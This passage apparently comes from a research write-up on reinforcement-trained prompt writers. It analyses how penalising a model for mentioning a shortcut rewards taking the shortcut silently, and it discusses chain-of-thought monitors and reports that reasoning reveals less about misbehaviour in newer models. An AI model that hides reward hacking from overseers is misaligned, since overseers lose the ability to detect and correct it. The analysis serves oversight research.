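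Training could still lead there gradually, through many small changes that each raise the reward. The p1 prompts show some movement. On IFBench, the prompt from the start of training is a normal paragraph. The one from step 500 scores higher and is shorter, with no capital letters at the start of its sentences and the constraints packed into long lists. Wording can evidently also drift without any gain in reward. On AIME, the reward stayed flat while the prompt changed from a long numbered guide to a short speech addressed to "MathMaster Pro".

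Short training and small updates probably helped keep the prompts readable. RLPE trains only a small set of added weights, and p1 trains all the weights in very small steps. The followers may also have helped because, unlike RLPrompt's, they had learned to follow instructions in English. Instruction training cannot be the whole explanation, since Batorski and colleagues found prompts of mostly meaningless characters that beat standard ones on a modern model.

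All of this is inference, because neither study varied these factors. A direct experiment would train the same writer for ten times as long, with and without a KL penalty, and track the perplexity of its prompts and how well they work when reworded. Until someone does this, the readable prompts from p1 and RLPE are evidence only about short training runs.

### Rewarding the text itself

If an overseer penalises a model for writing that it is taking a shortcut, the model can learn to stop mentioning the shortcut while still taking it.

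Suppose a shortcut increases the reward by s, and mentioning it reduces the reward by c. Compared with not taking the shortcut, a model gains s − c if it takes the shortcut and mentions it, and s if it takes it silently. Taking it silently therefore earns the most reward for any positive s and c. A larger penalty reduces the reward for honesty but does not discourage the shortcut.

When an instruction is rewarded only for its results, the reward doesn't depend on its wording, so it doesn't directly favour leaving things out. Omission can even lower the reward. Suppose a separate follower takes a shortcut 90% of the time when told to and 20% of the time otherwise. A writer that leaves the shortcut out of the instruction loses, on average, 70% of the extra reward the shortcut would earn. Training therefore favours text that conveys what the follower should do, although only the follower needs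 to understand it.

This difference disappears once a designer penalises the instruction for its content. GPS does this by having a judge deduct reward for prompts that contain the solution. That penalty may have caused the unfinished sentence in one of its prompts. GPS's second remedy, scoring the prompt on other questions, avoids the problem because it penalises the effect of a leaked answer, whatever the wording. Self-Guide has the reverse problem, since it rewards the model directly for favourable labels. A test is therefore more trustworthy if its result does not feed into the reward.

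Exposing written reasoning to the reward does not always cause visible damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a mistake at OpenAI, where the models that scored training runs sometimes had access to the reasoning of the model in training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. The reviewer also noted that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake.

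Written reasoning may also reveal less as models improve. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning has been effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warn that this may not remain so if training or scale changes. OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, found that the reasoning of its Astra model revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. A follower that can work out more without writing also depends less on its instruction, so developers would need to repeat the deletion and exchange tests whenever they replace the follower with a stronger model.
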